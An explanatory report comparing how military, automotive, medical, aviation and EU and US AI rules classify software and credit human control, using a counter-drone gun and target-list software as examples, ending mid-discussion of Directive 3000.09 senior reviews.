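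Testing helps less than one might expect. If software fails in a fraction p of trials, and the trials are independent, then:

chance of passing n trials without a failure = (1 − p)ⁿ

To be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below p, a tester needs about 3/p trials without a failure. If, for illustration, the Improbable level's limit of one in a million applied to each engagement, the tester would need about three million trials without a failure. At ten live trials a day, this would take more than 800 years, and a software update could invalidate all the results. A simulator can run three million trials far more quickly, but those trials only test how the software behaves towards simulated aircraft.

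This is why the Department of Defense uses the degree of control instead. Engineers can judge it from the design, before they have any record of failures, and they express it as a software control category.

### The five software control categories

| Category | What the software does |
|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware, with no planned way for anyone or anything to detect a problem and intervene before the mishap |
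| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene; or displays information that requires an operator to take a set action immediately to prevent or limit a mishap |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, with redundant, independent safeguards for each hazardous condition; or produces safety-critical information for critical decisions, with several such safeguards |
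| 4. Influential | Produces safety-related information for an operator's decisions, but no operator action is necessary to avoid a mishap |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over dangerous hardware and supplies no information that matters to safety |

Two of these names have different meanings in Directive 3000.09. In the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon is one whose operator selects the targets. In MIL-STD-882E, semi-autonomous software may act by itself, provided that something independent has time to intervene. A weapon under human supervision can therefore be autonomous under the directive but run on software that is semi-autonomous under the standard, and an official who copies the word from one form to the other will record the wrong class.

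The intervener doesn't have to be a person. The Department refers to a "control entity", which it doesn't define, and to "independent safety mechanisms". A separate circuit that cuts power to the gun whenever the gun points at the airfield could qualify, and may well react faster than a tired operator.

The category descriptions include notes on complexity that are now outdated. Category 1 includes complex software with interacting parallel processors and multiple interfaces, while category 2 includes moderately complex software with "no parallel processing, or few interfaces". Modern image recognition usually runs on parallel processors, so an assessor who took the notes literally might put most of it in category 1, whether or not anyone could intervene.

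Analysts assign a category to each software function rather than to the weapon as a whole. Under the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), they first break the system into functions, write down what would happen if each one failed, and rate the severity. They then trace the functions that matter to safety into the software design and rate each piece of software that carries them out.

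This can bring in functions that look harmless, such as the software behind a stop button, which never fires anything. The Department's definition of a safety-critical item includes anything designers use to reduce a hazard that could kill, so the stop function has to go through the same analysis as the trigger.

### The matrix and the work it requires

The assessor combines the control category with the severity to get a software criticality index. A lower number means more critical software:

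| Software control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index determines the level of rigour, meaning the minimum analysis and testing that the programme has to do. It also determines which risk level the programme must record if nobody specifies or finishes that work:

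| Index | Required analysis | Required testing | Risk level if the work is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code | In-depth safety testing | High |
| 2 | Requirements, architecture and design | In-depth safety testing | Serious |
| 3 | Requirements and architecture | In-depth safety testing | Medium |
| 4 | None | Safety testing | Low |
| 5 | None, once safety engineers confirm that the software has no bearing on safety | None | None |

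For the gun, analysing the requirements might reveal that nobody told the programmers what it should do when the radar loses a target. An architecture review could show that the stop command passes through the same processor as the target classifier, so one crash would disable both. Design analysis examines how each part is supposed to work, and code analysis checks whether the programmers built it that way.

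The Department of Defense states that the matrix "is not an assessment of risk", although it looks like a risk matrix. An index of 1 means that the software needs the most thorough examination. The risk might be acceptable once the programme has done that examination and fixed the problems it found. If the examination has not been done, the programme manager must either pay for it or formally ask someone with the proper authority to accept a High risk. This is a sound default, since ignorance about lethal software should count against it. However, it also lets a manager in a hurry skip the code analysis if a senior official is willing to accept the risk.

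The task descriptions are brief. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025), which proposes borrowing from the car industry's safety standard, criticises the military standard for doing little to define specific measures for each level of risk. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities partly fill this gap with a table of preferred activities for each level of rigour. They also warn buyers to write the tasks into the contract, because a programme that omits them from its statement of work will probably fail to meet the military's safety requirements.

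The same guidance lets a programme tailor the activities if both the buyer and the developer approve. Some flexibility is reasonable, because a missile and a hospital generator need different tests. But both parties usually want the system delivered on time, and neither will be exposed to the harm it could cause. An outside reviewer should ask to see which activities they removed and why.

### How much credit the matrix gives to human control

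Software that can kill has an index of 1 in both category 1 and category 2. If the owner of a fully autonomous weapon adds an operator who watches it and has a stop button, the required analysis and testing therefore stay the same. The two categories have different indexes only when the severity is Critical.

Lethal software should be examined just as closely when an operator might catch its errors in the few seconds before it fires. This may seem unfair to an owner who pays for operators around the clock, but if tests show that the operator does catch the errors, the programme can account for this later, when it estimates how likely the mishap is. The code analysis will also make that estimate better.

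Human approval can lower the rating slightly. Software that needs a person to complete its command may fall in category 3, which moves the index for lethal software from 1 to the less critical 2. The programme then no longer has to analyse the code, but it still has to analyse the requirements, architecture and design and do in-depth safety testing.

A "Yes" button alone is not enough to justify even that reduction. The Department expects category 3 systems to have redundant, independent safeguards for each hazardous condition, redundant sources of safety information, and a response fast enough for any time-critical situation. If the operator sees only the classifier's label and the picture from the classifier's own camera, there is only one source of safety information. An operator with three seconds per target may be unable to respond usefully at all. In either case the function does not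 meet the description of category 3, and a careful assessor would leave the index at 1.

Software that only assists people can also fall into the top class. A cockpit system that warns pilots to pull up before they hit a mountain does not move the aircraft's controls, but the pilots have to act on the warning immediately. If it fails or comes late, everybody on board may die. That puts the system in category 2 and gives it an index of 1, the same as software that flies the aircraft by itself. A soldier's aiming screen would get the same rating if the soldier relied on it for an instant warning that a friendly aircraft had crossed the line of fire.

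A note to category 2 oddly assumes that the time available to the operator "does not exceed the time required" for an adequate response. Taken literally, this means the operator has either just enough time or too little. The drafters may have meant the reverse, that the time required does not exceed the time available. For lethal systems the index is 1 under either reading, because software that leaves the operator too little time is effectively in category 1, where the index is also 1.

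Target-list software is the hardest case, and three assessors could reasonably give it three different indices:

- Nobody dies if the officers ignore the list, so no operator action is necessary to avoid a mishap. That suggests category 4 and an index of 3.
- Category 4 covers "safety-related" information, a term that the Department reserves for Marginal and Negligible consequences. Information that could get someone killed is "safety-critical", which points to category 3 and an index of 2, provided that the system has several independent safeguards.
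- If the officers check the list only against the data that produced it, those safeguards don't exist. No category describes this situation well, because category 2 displays are ones where a person must act to prevent harm, and here the harm comes from acting. A cautious assessor would still choose category 2 and an index of 1.

The difference is considerable because the most lenient reading requires no analysis of the design or the code. Under the strict reading of "safety-related", no system could ever fall in the matrix's cell for category 4 and Catastrophic severity, so the drafters were probably also using the term loosely. The officers' behavior is the best evidence for choosing between the readings. Category 3 is defensible if they regularly reject entries after consulting sources that the software never used, but not if they approve the list in a few seconds.

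A list-making program can also move up a category without changes to its code. The Department advises programmes to re-evaluate the control categories when they bring older software into a larger system. For example, mapping software that helped officers plan patrols needs a new category once somebody connects it to guns.

### Whether the tasks work for machine learning

All of this assumes that people can find dangerous faults by examining requirements, designs and code. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) describes the same assumption in the car industry's standard, that developing software with enough rigour will reduce the remaining risk of failure to an acceptable level. The assumption is plausible when programmers wrote the rules the software follows, because a careful reviewer can find their mistakes.

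A learned model gets its behaviour from examples. Programmers write code that adjusts millions of numbers until the model labels the training pictures correctly. Even if that code is flawless, the model could label white Cessnas as drones because the training pictures contained hardly any white aircraft. Green lists causes of failure such as biased or mislabelled data, rare cases missing from the data, and models that fit their training data too closely. A line-by-line code review would find few of them. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) likewise concludes that conventional engineering safety standards do not apply directly to the design of learned algorithms.

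Air Force officials recognised the problem when they drafted a successor, MIL-STD-882F, in January 2021. In a cover letter that Green quotes, they called the existing guidance on AI "woefully lacking" and wrote that safety analysts had for years assumed deterministic software. That term is imprecise, because many trained models also produce the same output every time for the same picture. The problem is that nobody can work out the output for a new picture by reading the code. The draft was to include a separate criticality matrix and index for AI, but both were unfinished.

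The successor has not appeared. Federal agencies are supposed to use outside standards where practical, so a Pentagon working group first looked for an outside replacement. According to Hales, it identified 31 candidates, found only one that seemed viable, and rejected that one partly because it had no mandatory risk matrix. DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that by October 2024 the group's technical experts had found 62 gaps in the current standard, and that the Pentagon had not decided whether to revise, cancel or replace it. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry for *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists that edition as the most current. The changes Hales describes do not affect the severity categories, control categories or matrix, so the 2012 tables appear to still be in force as of early December 2026.

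Newer guidance supplements the standard. Green describes fourteen level-of-rigour tasks for AI by Bruce Nagy, a Navy engineer, which cover requirements, architecture, algorithm design, algorithm code and testing. In each task, developers answer questions about the safety and reliability of the AI function. Which tasks they do depends on how much confidence they need. The Pentagon has also begun to teach this approach. DeLuca and Vega's *Workforce Development* (2024) outlines a course for safety engineers that covers a criticality index for machine learning and the evidence that shows whether a programme has completed its AI tasks.

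British researchers have concentrated on the safety argument that the evidence has to support. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, offer a method for justifying confidence in a learned component as part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *The Safety of Autonomy* argues that autonomy does not undermine existing safety processes, but that engineers must supplement them where machines learn to perceive and decide.

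What the gun can hit and who can stop it don't depend on whether its classifier uses handwritten rules or a neural network. The matrix's control category and severity rating therefore still seem to show which software needs the most attention. But the matrix can't make code analysis useful for finding faults that came from a model's data.

Engineers have to rely more on testing, and in one respect learned models are easier to test. Engineers can show a classifier thousands of labelled pictures and count its mistakes. NAVAIR (2021), the US Navy's aviation command, therefore suggests setting expectations for AI as a likelihood of success. This reintroduces probability, which the matrix was designed to avoid. By the formula above, if a classifier made no mistakes on 3,000 pictures of light aircraft, engineers could be 95% confident that it errs less than once in 1,000 pictures. But this holds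 only for aircraft, weather and cameras like those in the test. In a slide on the Pentagon's 2025 guidebook for testing AI, CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information centre, states, "Comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components".

One response is to limit what learned components may do, which *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* recommends along with thorough hazard assessments. On the gun, a short piece of conventional code could block any shot towards the airfield's approach path. Engineers can analyse that code line by line, and it would protect the Cessna even when the classifier and the operator are both wrong. It would not protect an aircraft that strays off the approach path.

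The existing rules may also be stricter than programmes realise. The Department of Defense requires a High rating when the tasks for index 1 software are "unspecified or incomplete". If a programme has reviewed every line of code around a neural network but has never specified how to check the network's training data, it has left out the work most likely to reveal a lethal fault. An assessor would have good grounds for recording the risk as High until somebody does that work.

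## How standards and laws for cars, aircraft, medical devices and AI credit human control

The Pentagon's matrix gives lethal software no credit for an operator who supervises it, and at most one step of credit for an operator who approves each action. Civilian standards and laws treat human control differently. In the car industry, an alert driver can lower the requirements for potentially fatal software by two levels, and American law can exempt medical software from regulation altogether if a doctor can review its reasoning.

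### Cars: how many drivers could avoid the crash

ISO 26262 is the main international safety standard for the electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Engineers use it to score a possible malfunction in a particular driving situation on three scales. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* lists these as severity, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries); exposure, from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability); and controllability, from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult to control or uncontrollable).

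Exposure means how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous, not how often the malfunction happens. ISO 26262, like the Pentagon's matrix, can therefore classify software without an estimate of its failure rate.

The three scores determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. Below A, the maker's ordinary quality management is enough. Jama Software's *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?* reproduces the full grid, which turns out to follow a simple sum as long as none of the scores is zero:

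severity + exposure + controllability = 10 for ASIL D, 9 for C, 8 for B, 7 for A, and 6 or less for ordinary quality management

Suppose a fault makes a lane-keeping feature steer towards the central barrier of a motorway at 110 km/h. The crash could kill, so the severity is S3. Motorway driving is routine, so the exposure is E4. Only the controllability depends on the driver:

| Who could correct the steering | Controllability | Sum | Required level |
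|---|---|---|---|
| An attentive driver, against a gentle pull that almost anyone could overcome | C1 | 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 | ASIL B |
| An attentive driver, against a stronger pull that most people could overcome | C2 | 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 | ASIL C |
| Nobody, because the driver is asleep or the seat is empty | C3 | 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 | ASIL D |

Without a driver, the maker has to use stricter design and test methods and more independent reviewers.

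Synopsys' *What is ASIL* criticizes these definitions for depending on adverbs, since "usually" avoiding injury could mean 60% of the time or 90%. An annex to ISO 26262 partly resolves this by associating C1 with at least 99% of drivers avoiding the harm, C2 with 90% to 99%, and C3 with fewer than 90%. At most one driver in 100 therefore fails to avoid the harm at C1, and at most one in ten at C2, so one level of credit corresponds to roughly a tenfold cut in the failure rate. A gun operator who failed to catch one wrong target in ten would be on the border between C2 and C3, and would earn one level of credit or none.

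The percentages don't specify which drivers, roads and weather the engineers should assume. SAE's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2023) gives a method and example results, but only for collisions involving the systems that control a vehicle's motion.

It is also hard to prove that 99% of drivers would cope. A maker would need about 300 test drivers, all of them successful, to be 95% confident of that figure, by the formula for trials without a failure. It would need 29 to show with the same confidence that 90% would cope. The annex accepts 20 successful runs as support for C2, which demonstrates a success rate of only about 86%. For C1 it lets makers rely on expert judgement, because a full test would be so large. The scores that lower the risk rating most therefore tend to have the least test evidence behind them. According to Jama Software, any hazard scored C0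 drops out of the ISO 26262 process, even a fatal one. A reviewer with limited time should start with the hazards that the maker has scored C0 or C1.

Drivers arguably deserve this much credit. A driver with both hands on the wheel feels the pull at once, through a sense that doesn't depend on the faulty software, and is already holding the control that corrects it. The operator of the counter-drone gun has neither advantage, so it would be a mistake to give the operator's "Yes" button the same C1 score as a steering fault.

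The credit also has to match what the driver is allowed to do. If a feature permits the driver to read a book until an alert sounds, engineers should score a driver who has to look up from the book, not one who was already watching the road. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions. A camera that works as designed but mistakes a white lorry for the sky falls under a companion standard, ISO 21448. Most of the gun classifier's errors would be of that type, so even a sound controllability score under ISO 26262 would cover only part of its danger.

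### Medical software: how much the output matters

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), in which national regulators agree on common approaches, proposed a grid for medical software in IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014). The grid combines the patient's condition with the importance of the software's output to the medical decision. The FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, gives it as follows, with IV as the category of highest impact:

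| What the output does | For a critical condition | For a serious condition | For a non-serious condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats or diagnoses | IV | III | II |
| Drives clinical management | III | II | I |
| Informs clinical management | II | I | I |

A stroke is a critical condition, because a patient can die or suffer permanent disability if treatment is late or wrong. Three programs could help the same hospital with it:

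- One reads a brain scan and supplies the diagnosis on which doctors begin treatment. It treats or diagnoses, so it is in category IV.
- Another marks scans that show signs of a stroke, so that a specialist looks at those first. It drives clinical management and is in category III.
- The last gathers the patient's records and lists the possible treatments. It informs clinical management and is in category II.

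Software for a critical condition is never placed in category I, the lowest. Even if it only lists treatments, it is in the same category as software that treats a non-serious condition by itself.

The rows are based on how the output is used, not on whether a doctor could detect an error in it. A diagnosis is in category IV whether a radiologist checks it against the scan for ten minutes or nobody checks it. The grid is stricter than ISO 26262 on this point, because careful review does not lower the category.

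However, it is easier for a manufacturer to get a lower risk rating by describing its product differently. Software that "marks a possible stroke" differs little from software that "diagnoses a stroke" when no specialist is on duty at night and a junior doctor treats whatever the software has marked. A specialist is also a weak safeguard against a stroke the software misses, because an unmarked scan goes to the back of the queue and the patient may be beyond help by the time anybody looks at it.

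The grid applies to software that is a medical device in its own right, so it leaves out the program built into an insulin pump. In January 2025 the forum followed it with longer guidance on software-specific risk, which gives examples linking particular features of software to particular risks (IMDRF, 2025). This approach is closer to the function-by-function method an assessor needs for the gun.

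### The American line between decision support and a regulated device

In the United States a developer may be able to avoid device regulation completely. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some software from the legal definition of a medical device, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on where the boundary lies. The software has to meet all four of these conditions:

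1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images or certain medical signals and patterns, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains.
2. It works with medical information, which the CITI Program, a provider of research training, describes as including patient data and trusted clinical references.
3. It supports a health professional's decision and does not drive it.
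4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that the developer does not intend them to "rely primarily" on it. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) gives the statutory wording.

Two of the three stroke programs analyse brain scans, so they count as medical devices however closely a doctor supervises them. The third, which lists treatments, might not count as a device if it shows the doctor why it lists each one. A version for patients probably would, because tools for patients and caregivers are generally devices, according to the CITI Program.

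The current guidance dates from 6 January 2026 and replaced a version from 2022. According to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), the FDA will now ease enforcement for certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment. This makes the human check less reliable, because a doctor can accept a single recommendation without the thought needed to choose among three.

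JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* warns that even lower-risk software can still fall under the FDA's oversight if its use is time-critical. This is sensible, because nobody has time to review the basis for a recommendation when a patient is seconds from cardiac arrest.

The revision was part of a wider loosening of FDA oversight. The agency's commissioner presented it as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" (Gonzalez and Newberger, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, 2026). Gonzalez and Newberger found it unusual that the FDA had made such changes without seeking public comment. A day later, the agency withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software (Sheppard Mullin, *“Deregulation” on the Menu*, 2026).

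The last of the four conditions is the most useful for rating other systems because it requires the software to show the person the reasons for its recommendation, not just a "treat" or "engage" label. But the condition concerns what the developer intends to make possible, so a clear explanation on the screen can meet it even if the doctors have 15 patients waiting and never read it. The benefit of meeting it is also much larger than the benefit of having an attentive driver in the car industry, where the maker of potentially fatal software usually still has to reach ASIL B.

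### Aircraft: levels of AI and what each one adds

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI by its relationship to the human user. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) described four levels. The last column below gives the main evidence that each level adds. For level 3, where EASA's guidance is only a draft, the entry is an inference from the person's reduced role.

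| Level | What the AI does | Main additional evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information automatically, with no link to decisions | Little about people, since no user interacts with it directly |
| 1 | Helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide | That the learned component works on representative data, and that users get explanations they can use |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | That the person can notice a problem, override the system and recover |
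| 3 | Operates with limited or no human intervention in real time | That the system stays safe when the person is slow, remote or absent |

At level 1, a camera that recognises runways alerts the pilots that the aircraft is drifting left of the runway. At level 2, it steers the aircraft back while the pilots watch, so its maker also has to show that the pilots would notice a wrong correction and could undo it close to the ground. At level 3, it lands a cargo aircraft with no crew on board, so its maker cannot rely on human vigilance to make up for a weak camera.

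EASA divides the levels further. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the AI assists people generally at level 1A and helps them with decisions at 1B. The personal blog mefby describes 3A as a system that a person safeguards from a distance and can take over when alerted, and 3B as one with no human involvement. In the terms used for the gun, 3A is a weak form of human supervision, because the person depends on the system's own alerts to know when something is wrong.

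In addition to this level, EASA assigns each AI system an assurance level that reflects how much damage a failure could do, according to mefby. The agency wants the amount of evidence to match both the safety risk and how much people rely on the system. A person's presence mostly changes which evidence the maker has to produce. A level 2 system needs evidence about the crew's training, alerts and means of override that a system without a crew would not need. EASA states that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

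Under its rule for AI tools in approved organisations, such as airlines' maintenance departments, a tool may need no formal qualification if people fully and independently verify its outputs. It does need qualification if people rely on an output in safety-related work without such verification. Suppose a program examines photographs of engine blades for cracks. An inspector who also examines every blade verifies the program's outputs. An inspector who examines only the blades the program has marked is relying on it for the rest, including any cracked blade it missed.

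Most of this is not yet binding. EASA proposed detailed specifications in November 2025 and planned a second proposal for 2026 to incorporate them into the rules for each branch of aviation. The specifications cover levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. In June 2026, EASA published draft guidance on level 3, which covers operations where the user is somewhere else or not present at all. EASA (2026) took comments on the draft until 12 August.

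### The EU AI Act: which systems are high-risk

The European Union's AI Act is a general law whose most demanding rules apply to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes two ways a system can qualify. First, the AI can be a product covered by EU safety law, or a safety component of one, if that law also requires an outside body to assess the product. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example. Second, the AI can have one of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as ranking emergency calls or protecting the safety of a power grid.

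Only systems on the Annex III route can use the exemption in Article 6(3). It covers an AI system that poses no significant risk of harm and meets at least one of these conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in people's past decisions, and isn't meant to replace or influence those decisions without proper human review.
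- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles individuals can't use the exemption. Software that sorts emergency calls by language could plausibly qualify, since the dispatcher still hears every caller. Software that ranks the calls by urgency could not qualify, even if a dispatcher confirms each ambulance, because a caller wrongly placed at the bottom of the list may wait too long before anyone corrects the mistake.

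The company that provides the system makes this judgement itself. In return for the exemption, it must document its assessment and enter the system in a public database, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026). In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act so that the public entry no longer has to summarise the company's grounds, although authorities can still request the full assessment. Outsiders will therefore find it harder to spot an unjustified claim of "preparatory work".

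Under the same amendment, AI on the product route does not count as a safety component if people use it solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, convenience, automation or performance. But AI whose failure would endanger health and safety does count, however its provider describes it. For example, a program that suggests ways to shorten an operation with a surgical robot is a safety component if a bad suggestion could lead the robot to cut an artery, even if its maker calls it a convenience.

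Under the Commission's draft, a provider similarly can't avoid the high-risk class by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its examples or marketing promote them. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft also covers linked and "agentic" AI systems that coordinate actions for a high-risk purpose. Under that approach, a company could not avoid the high-risk class by splitting one dangerous system into several harmless-looking programs.

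### The duty of human oversight

Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Article 26 requires organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it.

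The order of these steps is the best part of the Act's design, because a provider on the product route can't get a lower class by promising an attentive operator. Oversight is one of the duties that follow from the class. The weak point is that Article 14 sets no minimum time for a decision and no share of errors that the overseer has to catch. A provider could therefore install a working stop button that nobody can reach before the harm is done. A strict authority could find that such oversight isn't "effective", but the text gives it no figure to enforce.

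Several of the most dangerous civilian machines are not directly subject to this duty. The *EU AI Act* mostly leaves the requirements for cars and aircraft to sector laws, and the 2026 amendment did the same for machinery. Article 109 requires the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules on AI safety components for vehicles, and a parallel provision covers aviation. The Act still applies directly to medical devices.

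Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the gun at the air base is outside the Act in all four configurations. The Act would cover an identical gun used by a civilian police force, but might not class it as high-risk, because Annex III doesn't list weapons and EU machinery law excludes them. The drafters probably left weapons to other laws, so the absence of a high-risk label isn't evidence that a weapon is safe.

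### What applies in late 2026

The high-risk requirements do not apply yet, because the 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the product route. One reason was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the harmonised standards for high-risk AI, on quality management.

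The Commission's guidelines on classification are also still a draft, which it published on 19 May 2026 and opened for comment until 23 July. Secure Privacy expected a final version by the end of the year. The final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

If a provider lawfully sells at least one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A hospital could buy a new device in 2030 whose maker never had to show that a person could oversee it, as Article 14 requires. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

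### The American test for federal agencies

The United States has no general equivalent of the AI Act, but the White House's Office of Management and Budget sets rules for how federal agencies use AI. Its memorandum M-25-21, from April 2025, defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, health or safety.

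Under the memorandum, AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight. The classification depends on how much weight the system's output carries in a decision, which is a better measure of control than whether a person signed off. For example, if a dam's operators normally open the floodgates when software advises it, without consulting anything else, the software's output is a principal basis for their action even though they open the gates themselves.

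M-25-21 doesn't set a threshold for "principal". Suppose the dam's operators also look at a weather forecast but have never gone against the software. An agency could then call the software one of two sources. The operators' constant agreement wouldn't prove that they rely on it either, because the software may have been right every time. The agency would have to find out what they do when the software is wrong.

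Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to apply minimum practices to high-impact AI or stop using it. They have to test a system before use, assess its effects, monitor it, train its operators and ensure suitable human oversight. They can waive a practice in writing if following it would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct critical work. The memorandum doesn't apply to AI in national security systems. By law, these include equipment that is an integral part of a weapon, so the gun is outside these rules too.

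### Which schemes give credit too easily

| Scheme | How a person's involvement can lower the class | What evidence about the person it requires |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (cars) | By up to two levels for a fatal hazard, or entirely at C0 | That enough drivers could avoid the harm, by test or expert judgement |
| IMDRF grid (medical software) | By one or two categories, if the output matters less to the decision | None |
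| FDA line (medical software) | By removing the software from device regulation | That the professional is able to review the basis of a recommendation |
| EASA levels (aircraft) | By reducing the evidence needed about the AI, if people rely on it less | That the human role is workable, or that people independently verify a tool's output |
| EU AI Act | By exempting preparatory or narrow tasks on the Annex III route | For the exemption, a documented assessment; for high-risk systems, that people can understand, override and stop them |
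| M-25-21 (US agencies) | By making the output less than a principal basis for the decision | For high-impact systems, training and suitable oversight |

ISO 26262 gives the most explicit discount for human control, and it is the only one of the six that attaches a number to the person's performance. An outsider can therefore challenge a score by putting 30 drivers in a simulator and counting the crashes. Nobody can use a similar test to challenge the claim that software merely "informs" a doctor.

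The FDA line and the Article 6(3) exemption are the easiest to abuse, because the developer makes the first judgement and benefits greatly if it is favourable. The EU at least requires a written assessment that an authority can request. The argument for leniency in both cases is that heavy regulation would keep useful tools from doctors and dispatchers, whose unaided errors also kill people. This is a good reason to keep requirements light for software that only assists, but not to let the developer's description determine whether the software fits that category.

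None of these schemes applies to the military program that lists suspected enemy positions, but applying their reasoning to it can give very different results. Suppose officers approve the program's entries after checking them only against the data that produced the list. A developer could use the FDA's reasoning to call the program decision support, because the officers can see the basis of each entry. Under the test in M-25-21, the list would be the principal basis for a strike. Under EASA's rule for tools, the officers would get no credit as verifiers, because they have no independent source.

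EASA's rule is the best one to use for that program and for the gun. But an assessor can't use it to estimate how often a person with independent evidence will catch an error, and the car industry's percentages are a better model for that. An assessor could combine the two by giving an operator credit only if they have a source of information that the software did not produce and tests show that they stop at least nine in ten wrongful shots.

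## How armed forces and treaty negotiators sort autonomous weapons

The civilian laws don't cover the gun at the air base, so its classification depends on military rules. The main American one, Directive 3000.09, separates weapons that senior officials must approve twice from those that can go through the ordinary buying process. It does not give weapons a risk score.

### Which weapons need senior review

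The Department of Defense gives officials a flowchart for any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon that they want to develop or put into service. A weapon skips the senior review if the answer to any of these questions is yes:

1. Does an earlier senior approval already cover the weapon, or do its users intend it to work only as a semi-autonomous weapon?
2. Does it attack objects under an operator's supervision, to defend a base with people on it, or a crewed vehicle, ship or aircraft, against time-critical or saturation attacks?
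3. Does it attack objects under an operator's supervision, to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles or vessels?
4. Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects?

A saturation attack sends so many weapons at once that the defenders can't deal with them one by one.

The gun is exempt from the review at the first question in its assistance-only and human approval configurations, provided that nobody intends to use it in a more autonomous mode. Under human supervision, it is exempt at the second question because it defends a base with people on it. Only the fully autonomous configuration needs the review. If the base replaced the gun with a fully autonomous jammer, the jammer would be exempt at the fourth question, where supervision is not a criterion.

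The supervised gun is therefore exempt from senior review, even though MIL-STD-882E puts its software in the most critical class. The exemption depends on the weapon's purpose and what it aims at, not on how many people it could kill by mistake. A weapon that aims only at objects can still kill people, because some of those objects, such as aircraft, carry people.

Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, defends the exemption on the grounds that armed forces have used such defences for decades and ordinary reviews are enough for them. Horowitz worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the Directive in 2023. The main example is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has protected Navy ships since 1980. A person normally controls it directly, but can switch it to automatic mode when there are too many incoming threats to track. Its long record is good evidence about the Phalanx at sea,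 but much weaker evidence about a new gun with a learned classifier beside a civilian airfield, which would get the same exemption.

The words "time-critical or saturation attacks" narrow the exemption. A hobbyist's quadcopter hovering near the fence is probably not attacking anything. If the base intended the supervised gun to shoot down stray drones routinely, a strict reader would send it to senior review. A lenient reader would object that nobody can tell a stray drone from an attacker until it is too late. The Directive does not settle the point.

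The exemptions have also grown. The earlier Department of Defense version covered static defence of crewed installations and onboard defence of crewed platforms, and it expressly ruled out selecting humans as targets. The 2023 version limits the exemption to "materiel targets" but adds networked defence, in which the weapon may be far from the base it protects, and the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. This last exemption doesn't require a time-critical attack, and it is the hardest of the four to justify because a gun defending an uncrewed boat endangers people nearby as much as one defending a barracks would, while protecting only a machine.

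An exempt weapon still requires testing, a legal review and operator training. Officials are supposed to document why it is exempt, once before formal development and again before fielding. Commanders need specific approval to use or modify a weapon in a way that takes it outside its exemption. For example, if half the operators were ill, the base commander would need that approval before leaving the supervised gun running unattended.

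### What the reviewers must see

The first review comes before "formal development", which for most weapons starts after the preliminary design review. Research, experiments and prototypes come earlier and need no senior approval, though Horowitz says people inside the Pentagon often get this wrong. But under the Directive, any operational use of a prototype counts as fielding, so a prototype can't be used in combat without senior approval.

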